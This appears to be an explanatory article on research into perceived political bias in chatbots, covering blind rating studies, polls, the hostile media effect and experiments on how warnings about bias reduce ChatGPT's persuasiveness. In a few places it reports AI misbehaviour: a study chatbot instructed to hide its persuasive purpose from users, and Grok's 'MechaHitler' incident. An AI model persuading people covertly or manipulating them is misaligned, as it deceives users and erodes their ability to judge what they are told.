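Grok looks quite different in a test based on survey answers. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers with those of American voters in the Cooperative Election Study, a national survey with 60,000 respondents in 2022. It uses principal components analysis on 46 policy questions to find the single scale on which people's answers differ most. On that scale, strong Democrats averaged −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. In a repeat of the analysis with the 2024 survey, xAI's Grok models were on average the most conservative of those tested.

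Both results can be correct. The most conservative member of a left-leaning group may still be left of centre, and the two projects may have tested different versions of Grok. The tasks also differed, since the voter survey offered fixed options and the raters read several sentences of argument.

Grok's rating might also have changed the most if raters had known the chatbots' names. Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, and a reader who knew that might have looked for a right-wing slant, or given a left-leaning sentence the benefit of the doubt. Blind rating removes this influence, which helps when the aim is to study the text. But Grok's users know which chatbot they are using, so the ratings may be a poor guide to what they think of it.

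The late-summer ratings are more than a year old and predate GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. Hall told Harrison that surveys this large are too expensive to run regularly. He suggested that companies could instead periodically survey small groups of users and train AI models to predict their reactions, though he said in 2025 that AI could not yet do this accurately. In June 2026, after seeing the Post's results, he said he was surprised that the other leading models had not caught up with Gemini in neutrality.

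### What agreement between the parties shows

The hostile media effect cannot explain the ratings, because Democrats mostly saw a slant toward their own party. Party loyalty can make readers more or less sensitive to slant, but it gives Democrats no reason to imagine a bias in their own favour.

The differences between companies are even harder to explain by readers' prejudices. Some Republicans may assume that all AI is left-wing and mark every answer down, but that would lower OpenAI's and Google's scores alike, because readers didn't know which company's chatbot wrote which answer. Something in the answers must have made OpenAI's look more slanted than Google's.

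Agreement was somewhat weaker in the second round, when Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models for which Hall gives results by party. Democrats and independents both saw less slant than Republicans. Democrats had not necessarily changed their minds between rounds, since the earlier count covered companies and the later one individual models.

The remaining gap between the parties is difficult to interpret, because readers may start from different ideas of the centre. In a simple model of how people judge an answer:

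*perceived slant* = position of the answer − reader's idea of the centre

The same ratings can imply different positions for an answer, depending on where each party's centre is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Republicans rate an answer −0.25 on average and Democrats rate it −0.05. If the Republicans' centre is at +0.10 and the Democrats' is at −0.10, the answer's position is −0.15. If the Republicans' centre is at 0 and the Democrats' is at −0.20, its position is −0.25. If the Republicans' centre is at +0.20 and the Democrats' is at 0, its position is −0.05.

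The ratings therefore suggest that the answers lean left of what most readers consider balanced, but they do not show whether Republicans exaggerate the slant or Democrats overlook part of it. Either is plausible. A Republican who knows the arguments for school vouchers will quickly notice when an answer leaves them out, while a Democrat may not notice. But a Republican who has heard many accusations of left-wing bias may see bias in a harmless phrase.

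The survey also asked people to look for bias, which few do when they use a chatbot. Respondents could answer "neither", but the question may still have made them more critical. Like a general suspicion of AI, this would affect how much slant people saw overall more than how the companies ranked.

### Whether readers were calling facts slanted

A reader may call an answer left-leaning because it reports a fact that helps the left. If that happened often, the ratings would partly reflect which facts each party finds inconvenient, and a company could improve its score by making its answers less accurate.

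Westwood, Grimmer and Hall do not believe this explains their results. Their main reason is that the topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot resolve. Hall told Schaul that chatbots can answer a question like "What is the speed of light?", but that on most political questions "you have to add your values on top" of the facts. The death penalty answer from Alibaba's model supports this view, because its statement that abolition "promotes fairness" is a moral judgement. A reader who called that statement slanted was not rejecting a fact.

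But several of the 30 topics depend heavily on evidence. Economists can study how a higher minimum wage affects employment and how tariffs affect prices, and an answer that reports their findings may help one party. Questions about values also raise factual issues, such as whether the death penalty deters murder and how often courts convict innocent people. A chatbot has to choose which of these facts to mention, and readers could object to the choice, the facts or both.

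The researchers' second reason is that Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many topics. This rules out the idea that only Republicans were complaining about unwelcome facts, but facts may still have played a part. A Democrat may also call an accurate answer about tariffs left-leaning because she recognises her own party's position in it.

Google's scores are better evidence for the researchers' view. Its models answered the same 30 questions as the other companies' models, and the facts were the same for all of them. If reporting the facts were enough to make an answer look left-leaning, Google's answers should have looked left-leaning too.

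However, Google's models might have achieved their scores partly by leaving out facts or treating settled matters as open. In the Post's test, which used the study's questions, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory for resources. Presenting two sides of every issue would earn good ratings on the death penalty, but it could make answers about tariffs less informative. Researchers would have to check the accuracy of the answers as well as their perceived slant to tell whether Google's models were fairer or just more evasive.

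*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* proposes that models lean left partly because training teaches them to rely on sources such as scientific journals, public health agencies and established newspapers. On climate change and vaccines, repeating the expert consensus can align a model with Democrats. The article cites 2024 research by Fulay and colleagues, who found that training models only to value truthfulness still tended to give them a modest left-wing lean. Facts therefore plausibly account for some of the perceived slant, but the article also lists causes unrelated to accuracy, such as developers who live among liberals and don't notice the resulting tilt.

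Parties also change their positions, as the Republicans did on tariffs. According to the article, most conservatives accepted the constitutional guarantee of birthright citizenship until recently, so a model that defends it today sounds more left-wing than it would have a few years ago. Birthright citizenship was one of the topics in the rating study.

Since the data are public, other researchers could compare topics where evidence matters a lot, such as tariffs, with topics that are almost entirely about values. If readers saw just as much slant on the values topics, that would weaken the case that they were reacting to facts. Hall and his colleagues planned a more direct test, with questions on which the facts are clear. He told Harrison that readers might perceive bias even in an answer that takes the tone of "I'll just tell you facts".

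## Who believes chatbots are biased, and where the belief comes from

Republicans are more likely than Democrats to think chatbots are biased against their own party, but many Americans have no firm opinion. Pollsters more often ask whether people trust AI or find it accurate, and the answers are of little use for judging whether people see it as politically biased. People who think chatbots are biased may have got the idea from a chatbot's answers, from politicians or advocacy groups, or from what they know about the chatbot's owner.

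### What the polls asked

Elon University in North Carolina asked about bias most directly. Its survey of 1,020 US adults, conducted by the polling firm Ipsos on 19–21 April 2024, asked whether AI systems' answers about politics and public policy were "mostly fair to" or "mostly biased against" the views and experiences of various groups (Rainie and Husser, 2024, *AI & Politics ’24*). Respondents judged each group separately, so they could say the answers were biased against both parties.

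| AI answers are mostly biased against | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 23% | 36% | 15% |
| Democrats | 18% | 23% | 14% |

Nearly two thirds of adults were not sure: 63% when the question was about Republicans and 64% when it was about Democrats.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see bias against either party, and also against men and White people, so some of their suspicion was general. In the same survey, 39% of Republicans but only 17% of Democrats lacked confidence that they would get accurate news during the election. Subtracting the share of each party's supporters who saw bias against the other party from the share who saw bias against their own gives a rough estimate of the partisan part. The difference was 13 points among Republicans and practically zero among Democrats.

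These figures are out of date. Companies have since replaced every chatbot that people were using in April 2024, far more Americans now use chatbots, and Donald Trump has returned to the White House. DiGiuseppe and Robison have more recent evidence, from December 2025 and early January 2026, but only about ChatGPT. Among participants who had read no warning about bias, Republicans were still more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party, though most of these participants did not have strong opinions on the matter. The figures are a poor substitute for a national poll because the researchers recruited people through an online panel and asked the question just after ChatGPT had tried to talk them out of an economic belief.

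The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), a larger survey, reports that 57% of voters have little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events, with 29% trusting it "not very much" and 28% "not at all". Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people on 1–4 June 2026. Because the 57% figure covers both accuracy and bias, it does not show that most voters believe AI is biased.

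The phrase "accurate and unbiased" combines two judgments, so a voter who thinks chatbots are fair but make things up will give the same answer as one who thinks they are accurate but favour Democrats. If, of the 57 in every 100 voters who distrust AI, 30 doubt only its accuracy, 12 doubt only its fairness and 15 doubt both, then 27 suspect bias. If the numbers are instead 10, 25 and 22, then 47 do. The poll result would be the same in both cases. The poll also can't identify people who trust a chatbot despite thinking it leans left.

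The party split suggests that people were not mainly thinking about bias. According to The Center Square, 39% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats and 28% of independents trusted AI "a great deal". These figures probably combine the top two answers, because otherwise hardly anyone would have picked a middle option. Either way, Republicans were slightly more trusting than Democrats, whereas concern about left-wing slant would be expected to make them less trusting. Age made a bigger difference. Among people over 65, 64% had little or no trust, compared with 54% of those under 30.

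Republicans have also been warming to AI in general. Axios (2026) reports a Harris poll in which 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Democrats were more worried about AI's effect on their careers and wages. A Democrat who fears for her job may say she distrusts AI without having any view on whether it is politically biased.

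AP-NORC asked 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026 how confident they were that information from AI is "reliable and factual". About half (49%) were not very or not at all confident, down from 64% in 2024. And 41% thought chatbots' results are rarely or never based on facts, compared with 34% who thought so of media reporting. Neither question mentions politics or bias.

Yet even a question about facts may partly measure worry about bias. In the same poll, 63% of people said it is extremely or very important that information they consider factual provide more than one viewpoint. These people may not consider a one-sided answer factual even if every sentence in it is true.

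Many voters also express doubt about AI when asked only about accuracy. In May 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters which they find more accurate on political candidates, answers from AI tools or information from the candidates themselves. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 36% chose the candidates, 14% chose AI, 14% said the two were equally accurate and 36% said neither was accurate. Among independents, 56% said neither. Doubts about accuracy, rather than a belief in bias, could account for much of the 57% in the Noble poll.

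These surveys cover only the United States. In a country with six or eight parties, someone who feels a chatbot is unfair to her party may not mean that it leans left or right, so the American party figures can't be used to infer opinion there.

### Experience with the answers

People can see slant in chatbots' answers when researchers ask them to look for it, as the blind ratings showed, but ordinary use may not be the main source of the belief that chatbots are biased. If it were, users should hold that belief more often than non-users. Rainie and Husser found that users were more likely than non-users to have an opinion, and also more likely to say that the models were mostly fair to every group.

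People who already think well of chatbots are more likely to try them, which weakens that comparison. It still counts against the idea that reading a few answers is enough to turn people against a chatbot. The users in April 2024 were also early adopters, and people who have started since may judge chatbots differently.

The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative organisation that campaigns against left-wing bias in the media, has drawn a similar conclusion, with some frustration. Its project MRC Free Speech America (2026) suggests that users "do not recognize the slant" of what AI tells them. It cites interviews from October 2025 in which chatbot users said they generally trusted chatbots and generally distrusted the news media. Interviews cannot show how common this attitude is, but if people trust chatbots more than journalists, using them has evidently not led them to believe that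 chatbots are as biased as the press.

### Accusations by politicians

Many people could have heard that AI is biased before they asked it about politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Trump has often called AI "woke", and in July 2025 he signed an executive order on the subject. In 2023 Elon Musk blamed "woke" training data for what he saw as AI's left-wing bias.

Critics on the left have made different accusations. In 2019 the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez warned that human bias "gets automated" if nobody addresses it. She and other prominent Democrats worried that models would reproduce prejudice against groups of people. In early 2026, after AI companies and their executives had increased their political donations, left-wing organisers started the QuitGPT campaign, urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Someone who accepts Ocasio-Cortez's warning and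 supports QuitGPT could still tell a pollster that ChatGPT's answers are "relatively neutral" between left and right. Polls that offer only a left–right scale may therefore miss much of the suspicion on the left.

The Elon survey also included questions about bias against other groups. Among Black Americans, 33% thought AI's political answers were mostly biased against Black people, compared with 21% of White Americans and 19% of Hispanic Americans.

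An experiment gives the best evidence that accusations can create a belief in bias. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told randomly chosen participants, in a short paragraph, that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, more of them said afterwards that ChatGPT was biased against their own side. This happened among both Democrats and Republicans, with no statistically significant difference between the parties. Everyone in the study had talked with the same model, with the same instructions.

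It is harder to say how much of this was real belief. Participants had read the accusation only minutes earlier, and some may have just repeated it. The accusation also came from researchers, who stated it neutrally, and nobody contradicted it. People who hear an accusation in a speech by Trump already like or dislike him, and many Democrats might reject it for that reason alone. The study didn't follow participants over time, so it can't show whether a single accusation still affects them a month later.

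Trump has also embraced the AI industry while attacking "woke" models, and Axios suggests that his support for the industry may be reassuring some Republicans. If so, he could be making Republicans more suspicious of AI's answers but more favourable to AI in general, which would help explain why the Elon and Noble polls had opposite results.

### Advocacy groups and their press coverage

Advocacy groups supply much of the material for these accusations. In 2026, Fox News reported on several MRC complaints and described how three chatbots had answered a question about the latest news on Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. A few days earlier, Fox had published offensive posts from Platner's deleted Reddit account. Gemini began with Platner's good polls and endorsements and mentioned "scrutiny" of his online past only in general terms. ChatGPT mentioned the Reddit posts in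 its fourth point but focused on how Republicans were using them. Claude mentioned a different old post. The MRC said that Grok credited Fox's reporting.

The answers look more favourable to Platner than Fox's coverage was. But this was one question about a story a few days old, and the news outlet judging the answers had published the story they left out. A fair test would cover recent scandals on both sides and count what the chatbots left out. Google replied that it designs Gemini to give neutral responses that favour no ideology or candidate.

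Another of the MRC's examples shows a factual error rather than a political slant. The MRC said that in January ChatGPT had insisted that nobody named Charlie Kirk was ever assassinated, although a gunman had killed the conservative activist in September 2025. A model that doesn't search the web has no information about events after its training data ends, so it could make the same mistake about a Democrat, though a conservative reader could understandably see the error as political.

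The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, says it found a general bias across AI models. Its analyst Matthew Burtell said in Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* that the models tended to "lean center left". Most academic tests have also found a lean to the left. The Fox News article also described an earlier case in which Gemini, asked to evaluate all 100 US senators, named several Republicans and no Democrats as violating Google's hate speech policy.

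People who learn about chatbots from such coverage can therefore be right about the direction of the slant but misjudge its size. A story about one outrageous answer is easier to remember than an average score, and balanced answers rarely make the news. Neither article includes data on readers' opinions, so the effect of the coverage is a plausible guess.

The sources a chatbot cites can also arouse suspicion. Dan Schneider of the MRC told Fox that chatbots rely disproportionately on left-wing media. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested AI fact-checkers and found that conservatives trusted true headlines less than liberals did, even after a bot had confirmed them. The difference was small. If one liberal and one conservative were picked at random, the chance that the liberal reported more trust in the fact-checked headlines was about 23 percentage points higher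 than the chance that the conservative did. The study suggests that this may partly reflect conservatives' distrust of fact-checking sites such as Snopes, which the bots had to cite where they could. Readers who distrust those sites might reject an answer even if they don't object to its wording.

### The politics of owners

Some critics infer a chatbot's politics from those of its makers. Fox News pointed to OpenAI and Anthropic executives' "deep ties" to the Democratic Party and contrasted them with Musk's control of Grok. The inference is reasonable up to a point, since companies shape their models' answers.

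The public record often supports opposite conclusions about the same person's politics. Sam Altman of OpenAI once compared Trump to Hitler and donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. He also gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and has criticised the Democrats over innovation and wealth redistribution. DiGiuseppe and Robison used the first two facts in a warning for Republicans and the other two in a warning for Democrats. People's beliefs about OpenAI's politics may depend on which of these facts their usual news sources report.

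A company's business deals could also lead people to suspect its chatbots of bias. Brookings notes that Amazon agreed to pay $40 million to license a documentary about Melania Trump. A Democrat could take this as a sign that Amazon's chatbots will favour Republicans, though the deal is not evidence of what those chatbots write about political issues such as the death penalty.

### The hostile media effect

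Two people can read the same text and each think it favours the other side, which accusations and owners' politics don't explain. Psychologists at Stanford documented this pattern in television news in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985). They showed 144 students 36 minutes of American network news about a massacre in Beirut in September 1982. Christian militiamen had killed civilians in two refugee camps after Israeli forces moved into the west of the city, and much of the coverage concerned Israel's responsibility. Of the students, 68 were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings.

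| Judgement of the same news programmes | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

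Each side thought the programmes favoured the other. The neutral students saw a mild bias against Israel, so the coverage may have leaned slightly that way. But such a slant cannot explain why the pro-Arab students saw a bias in Israel's favour.

Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. The first is a difference in standards, where people convinced that most of the evidence supports their side think a report that gives both sides equal time is unfair, even if both sides agree about what was in it. The second is a difference in perception, where partisans notice or remember different things. The students' estimates of favourable and unfavourable references support the second mechanism, because pro-Arab and pro-Israeli students gave very different figures for the same 36 minutes. On both sides, students who said they knew more about the events saw more bias.

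Partisans do not always see hostile bias in the media. In a telephone survey of 160 voters before the 1980 presidential election, two thirds called the media generally fair, but 89% of those who saw bias said it was against their own candidate. In pilot studies after the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate newspaper and magazine articles, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these people felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was over.

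Few Democrats in the Elon poll saw bias in chatbots, and those who did were as likely to see it against Republicans as against their own party. The hostile media effect can therefore explain, at most, Republicans' suspicions. Perhaps Democrats in 2024 were like the voters in the pilot studies, who had no strong feelings about the matter. If so, their views could change as the parties fight more over AI, since warnings about ChatGPT's training data quickly raised Democrats' suspicions.

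The Stanford students all watched the same programmes, but ChatGPT can give different users different answers. Vallone and colleagues recognised a similar problem in their telephone survey, since Carter's and Reagan's supporters may have followed different news. Researchers studying chatbots have to show everyone the same answer to know whether people disagree about bias because they perceive answers differently or because they saw different ones.

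Wording still matters to partisans. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested whether people become more receptive to the other side's articles after a language model removes the loaded language. They did, which implies that perceived bias comes partly from the text and not only from the reader. The study used partisan news, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

### Does an AI byline look neutral?

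The hostile media effect can depend on who readers think wrote a text. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on genetically modified food in which partisans saw a hostile bias in an article when they thought a journalist had written it, but not when they thought a student had.

The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine is objective because it has no opinions of its own. Cloudy and colleagues tested the idea in 2021 with a Facebook preview of a news story headed "8 Key Findings from Newly Released Report on Abortion". When the story was attributed to an AI, people were more inclined to think of machines as objective, which in turn was associated with seeing less hostile bias. *AI journalists and reduction of perceived hostile media bias* (2022) reports further support from two later experiments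 by the same team, with 235 and 279 US adults.

The 2021 effect is weaker evidence than it may sound because it was indirect. The researchers randomly assigned the byline but not people's faith in machines, which may go with other traits that make them slower to see bias. A neutral headline also gives partisans very little to object to.

*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* describes a stronger test, using a full article that carefully balanced arguments for and against gun regulation. In two experiments with 1,197 Americans in total, people read the same article, supposedly from *USA Today*, under the byline of a human journalist, an AI or both. In each experiment, readers saw less hostile bias when they thought AI alone had written it. A joint byline made no overall difference.

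The AI byline affected only people whose attitude to AI was negative or moderate, although the researchers had predicted that people who liked AI would respond most. They ran the experiments in September and November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. The timing matters because readers had to imagine an AI journalist when few Americans had used a chatbot and almost nobody had heard chatbots called "woke".

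*Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, an experiment on political news, found that people thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones but liked and trusted the humans more. In *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, Jia and Liu (2021) varied both the slant of the news and its byline. Their gun regulation study found that headlines credited to a human with AI help seemed less credible than headlines credited to a human alone.

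AI did even worse against familiar news brands. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more trustworthy and which they would rather read. The researchers attributed each post to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious outlet called "AI News", varying the source independently of the headline. People judged news from AI as negatively as news from the opposing side's outlets, although the researchers had expected them to prefer AI. This held for both divisive and uncontroversial topics, and regardless of people's prior views of AI.

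These results don't necessarily conflict. Zoizner and colleagues told participants that "AI News" published stories "without any human intervention", and a reader could easily think such an outlet was neutral but careless with facts. The Noble poll blurred this same distinction between bias and inaccuracy. The distinction also fits AP-NORC's finding that only 9% of Americans would be extremely or very likely to consider information factual because an AI had verified it, compared with 39% if it came from a nonpartisan source.

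Being seen as objective did not make ChatGPT more persuasive either. *Artificial Influence?*, by Goel and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief. Those assigned to a conversation all talked with the same ChatGPT model, but the researchers told them it was ChatGPT, an expert or another survey respondent. The conversations made people less certain of the belief under every label. Certainty fell significantly more under the expert label than under the respondent label, but the ChatGPT label had no significant advantage over the respondent label. People who thought AI was objective were no more affected by the ChatGPT label than those who did not. The study did not measure perceived slant, so it leaves open whether people thought "ChatGPT" was fairer than the "expert".

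### Grok and its owner

Most of these experiments used an anonymous machine. Grok's name can suggest a political side in a way that "written by AI" does not.

Grok scored as the most left-leaning model when Hall and his colleagues hid the models' names from raters in late summer 2025, although its reputation would suggest that its answers lean right. That reputation comes largely from Musk's attacks on "woke" AI and from a few famous incidents. In Free Systems, Hall recalls one in which hasty changes to the model led Grok to adopt the name "MechaHitler".

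At about the same time, Republicans and Democrats were choosing different chatbots. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses 1,671,841 fact-checking requests that users of the social network X made to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI service, between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Both bots were available on X, so the platform's political make-up alone cannot explain the difference.

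Grok and Perplexity were both more likely to rate posts as inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts, so Republicans who chose Grok were not getting a fact-checker that favored their side. Quality doesn't explain their preference either. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, a difference too small to matter in a sample that size.

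Records of use can't show why people preferred one bot. Grok is X's own chatbot, and Musk's admirers may simply have heard more about it. The study therefore included an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which fact-checks from both Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but knowing that a fact-check came from Perplexity, whose owners are much less famous, had no such effect.

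People also choose chatbots by political leaning when the bots have no famous owner. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, most participants who could pick a fact-checking bot picked one that matched their political views. Bots that labelled headlines correctly still raised trust in true news and lowered trust in false news among both liberals and conservatives.

Grok's name probably affects how slanted its answers look, but the X study didn't test this. It measured whether people accepted fact-checks, and a person can reject a fact-check without thinking it is biased. A direct test would repeat the blind ratings but show half of the readers the name "Grok" above the answer. If Republicans who saw the name found less left-wing slant in the same answers than Republicans who didn't, and Democrats who saw it found more right-wing slant, the name would explain the difference.

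## What happens to trust and persuasion when people are told a chatbot opposes their party

People who have just read that ChatGPT is biased against their party change their minds less when they talk to it. Their general trust in chatbots also falls, but only slightly. Both findings come from an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, political scientists at Leiden University. In December 2025 and early January 2026, they had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT, most of them after reading a message about the chatbot.

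### The beliefs and the conversation

The researchers picked six beliefs that they say most academic economists reject. These included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen. Participants chose between each belief and an opposing statement, then rated their agreement with their choice from 0 ("none at all") to 4 ("a great deal"). Of the 2,414 people in the initial pool, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more of the six. The researchers chose one of these at random as the topic of each person's conversation.

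They call all six beliefs misconceptions, but the word fits some better than others. One is that the federal government, like a household, should cut spending when it is in financial difficulty. That is partly a view about what governments should do, so evidence alone can't refute it.

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed it to persuade the participant of the economists' view without making up evidence, but left it to infer what that view was. The model and the participant each wrote three messages, and the participant then answered the original question again. Anyone who switched to the opposing statement scored 0.

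### The four groups

The control group saw only a waiting screen. A second group read a general warning that no AI system is perfectly neutral and that ChatGPT's answers are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The text balanced this warning with the reassurance that companies work to reduce bias.

A third group read a claim that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Republicans read that its training data contained a lot of left-leaning material from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites. Democrats read that it contained a lot of right-leaning material from cable news, X and conservative websites. Participants could not register as pure independents. They had to say which party they were closer to, and they received the message meant for its supporters.

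The fourth group read a firmer version, which used the wording that training data "causes" slanted answers instead of the milder version's "may cause". It also included the facts about Sam Altman's donations and political remarks, and a photograph of him beside a politician from the other party. Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, and Democrats saw him with Donald Trump.

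Participants' ratings of ChatGPT's politics after the conversation confirmed that they had taken in both claims of out-party bias. In the control group, Republicans were more suspicious than Democrats, but there was no statistically detectable gap between the parties among people who had read either claim. These comparisons exclude participants who answered "don't know".

### How much persuasion the warnings removed

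In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on the scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among people who read the milder claim of out-party bias and by 0.86 among those who read the strongest message. The strongest message therefore reduced persuasion by:

(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 = 0.28, or 28%

ChatGPT was still persuasive in every group. After the strongest message, it had nearly three quarters of its usual effect, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 16% to 40%. The milder claim reduced its effect by 23%, with an interval from 9% to 35%.

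The researchers also compared the groups in a regression that adjusts for each person's topic and starting belief. The table shows how much more strongly each group agreed with the misconception afterwards than the control group did. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Message | Extra agreement (0–4 scale) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | 0.03 | −0.15 to 0.20 |
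| Claim of out-party bias | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Firmer claim plus Altman's politics | 0.34 | 0.17 to 0.51 |

The general warning had no detectable effect on how persuasive the chatbot was. A small reduction is still possible, since the upper end of the interval is a loss of about a sixth.

The strongest message combines firmer wording, donations, political remarks and a photograph, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. But the claim about training data produced most of the effect on its own, and the additions raised it by only 0.07 points, less than the margin of error. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that Altman's politics made any difference.

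The warnings also made people less likely to abandon their belief altogether. In the control group, 34.4% of participants ended with no agreement at all or chose the economists' statement, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest message.

The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats than Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). The claim of right-wing bias worked about as well on Democrats as the claim of left-wing bias did on Republicans, which is a little surprising because most tests have found that OpenAI's models lean left. At least in one short session, an accusation of bias seems to make a chatbot less persuasive even when most of the evidence contradicts it. Participants were told at the end that research on the direction of AI bias was "ongoing and inconclusive".

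### Source credibility and motivated reasoning

Psychologists have two well-established explanations for why a warning like this might work. Under the source credibility explanation, people give less weight to arguments from a source they consider biased. This takes very little effort, because they can decide that ChatGPT is partisan and ignore what it writes. Motivated reasoning takes more effort, because people look for reasons to reject evidence against a conclusion they want to reach, often one that suits their political side.

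The explanations predict different replies. People who have written ChatGPT off should be brief and dismissive, while people defending their side should argue. To test this, DiGiuseppe and Robison counted the words each participant wrote and used GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, to compare the transcripts in pairs. The model picked the more argumentative person in each pair and, in a separate run, the more dismissive one. Each transcript went through about 30 comparisons per trait.

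A Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method similar to the one behind chess ratings, then turned these choices into a score for each person. If two people have scores *a* and *b*, then:

*chance that the judge picks the first person* = e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b*)

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

People who read the strongest message wrote more and argued more than the control group. The researchers found little sign that these people were more dismissive, and concluded that the pattern best fits motivated reasoning.

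This result is better evidence against low-effort dismissal than for motivated reasoning, because a fair-minded person should also ask harder questions of an adviser described as slanted, even without party loyalty. If loyalty were the main cause, the warnings should have worked best on strong partisans, people who intensely dislike the other party and people whose misconception matched their own party's position. The effect did not differ significantly on any of these measures. The warnings also worked on people whose beliefs went against their party's line. A Republican who believes in rent control, for example, does not help her party by defending it. Comparisons between subgroups can miss moderate differences, so loyalty may still play some part.

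The transcripts also can't show that arguing was what protected people. Someone who had already decided not to believe ChatGPT would argue more too.

An experiment shows that people argue back even when nobody mentions a party. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive purpose.

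People in that third group reported more counterarguing and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the control group, an average of 3.4 compared with 3.0. This resembles what the Americans did after reading about ChatGPT's supposed bias. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain it with the persuasion knowledge model, in which people become more critical once they recognise an attempt to persuade them. This reaction evidently doesn't require partisan motives, though they may strengthen it.

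### Other warnings and labels

Nobody seems to have repeated the Leiden experiment in full. Several studies from 2026 are similar enough to show which kinds of message make people resist a chatbot, though their results are mixed.

A general warning can reduce persuasion if it is blunt enough. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in one, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the other. Some participants first read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, may emphasise one side and can be prompted "to persuade or manipulate". This warning reduced attitude change by 46% on average.

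The general warning in the Leiden experiment described almost the opposite motive, with companies trying to make their models balanced. That difference in wording is the most likely reason for the different results, though the topics and measures also differed. In the Grok experiment, also telling some people which way the model would argue had no further detectable effect. So people do not have to know the direction of a slant to resist it. They may only need some reason to think that the chatbot is not giving them a complete account, such as being told that their side will be treated unfairly or that someone may be using the chatbot to manipulate them.

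Warnings may have less effect when a chatbot has strong evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, and telling participants in advance that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. The study estimated at least a 97% probability that the AI kept half or more of its usual influence. The AI lost far more influence when researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Orchinik and Rand also suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes. Claims about rent control and trade deficits fall somewhere between the two, and on those topics, telling people that the chatbot was biased against their party clearly reduced persuasion.

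The result that seems most contradictory comes from *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), which tested national labels. The study introduced GPT-4o to 403 US adults as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". The model then argued against their view on government surveillance or social media. Before the conversation, people had less faith in the Chinese-labelled model's honesty and good intentions (*d* = 0.26), though not in its competence. Yet it changed their attitudes about as much as the American-labelled one did, and they didn't argue with it more.

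With 403 participants, Liu and colleagues could rule out only differences larger than about *d* = 0.28. They could therefore have missed an effect as large as that of the strongest message in the Leiden experiment, which changed beliefs by 0.22 standard deviations. Their Bayesian analysis does favour no difference, however. If there is none, the reason may be that Americans cannot infer from a chatbot's Chinese origin how fairly it will discuss whether social media makes people stupid. Information about who is speaking, known as a source cue, may have to bear on the subject before it changes how people treat the arguments.

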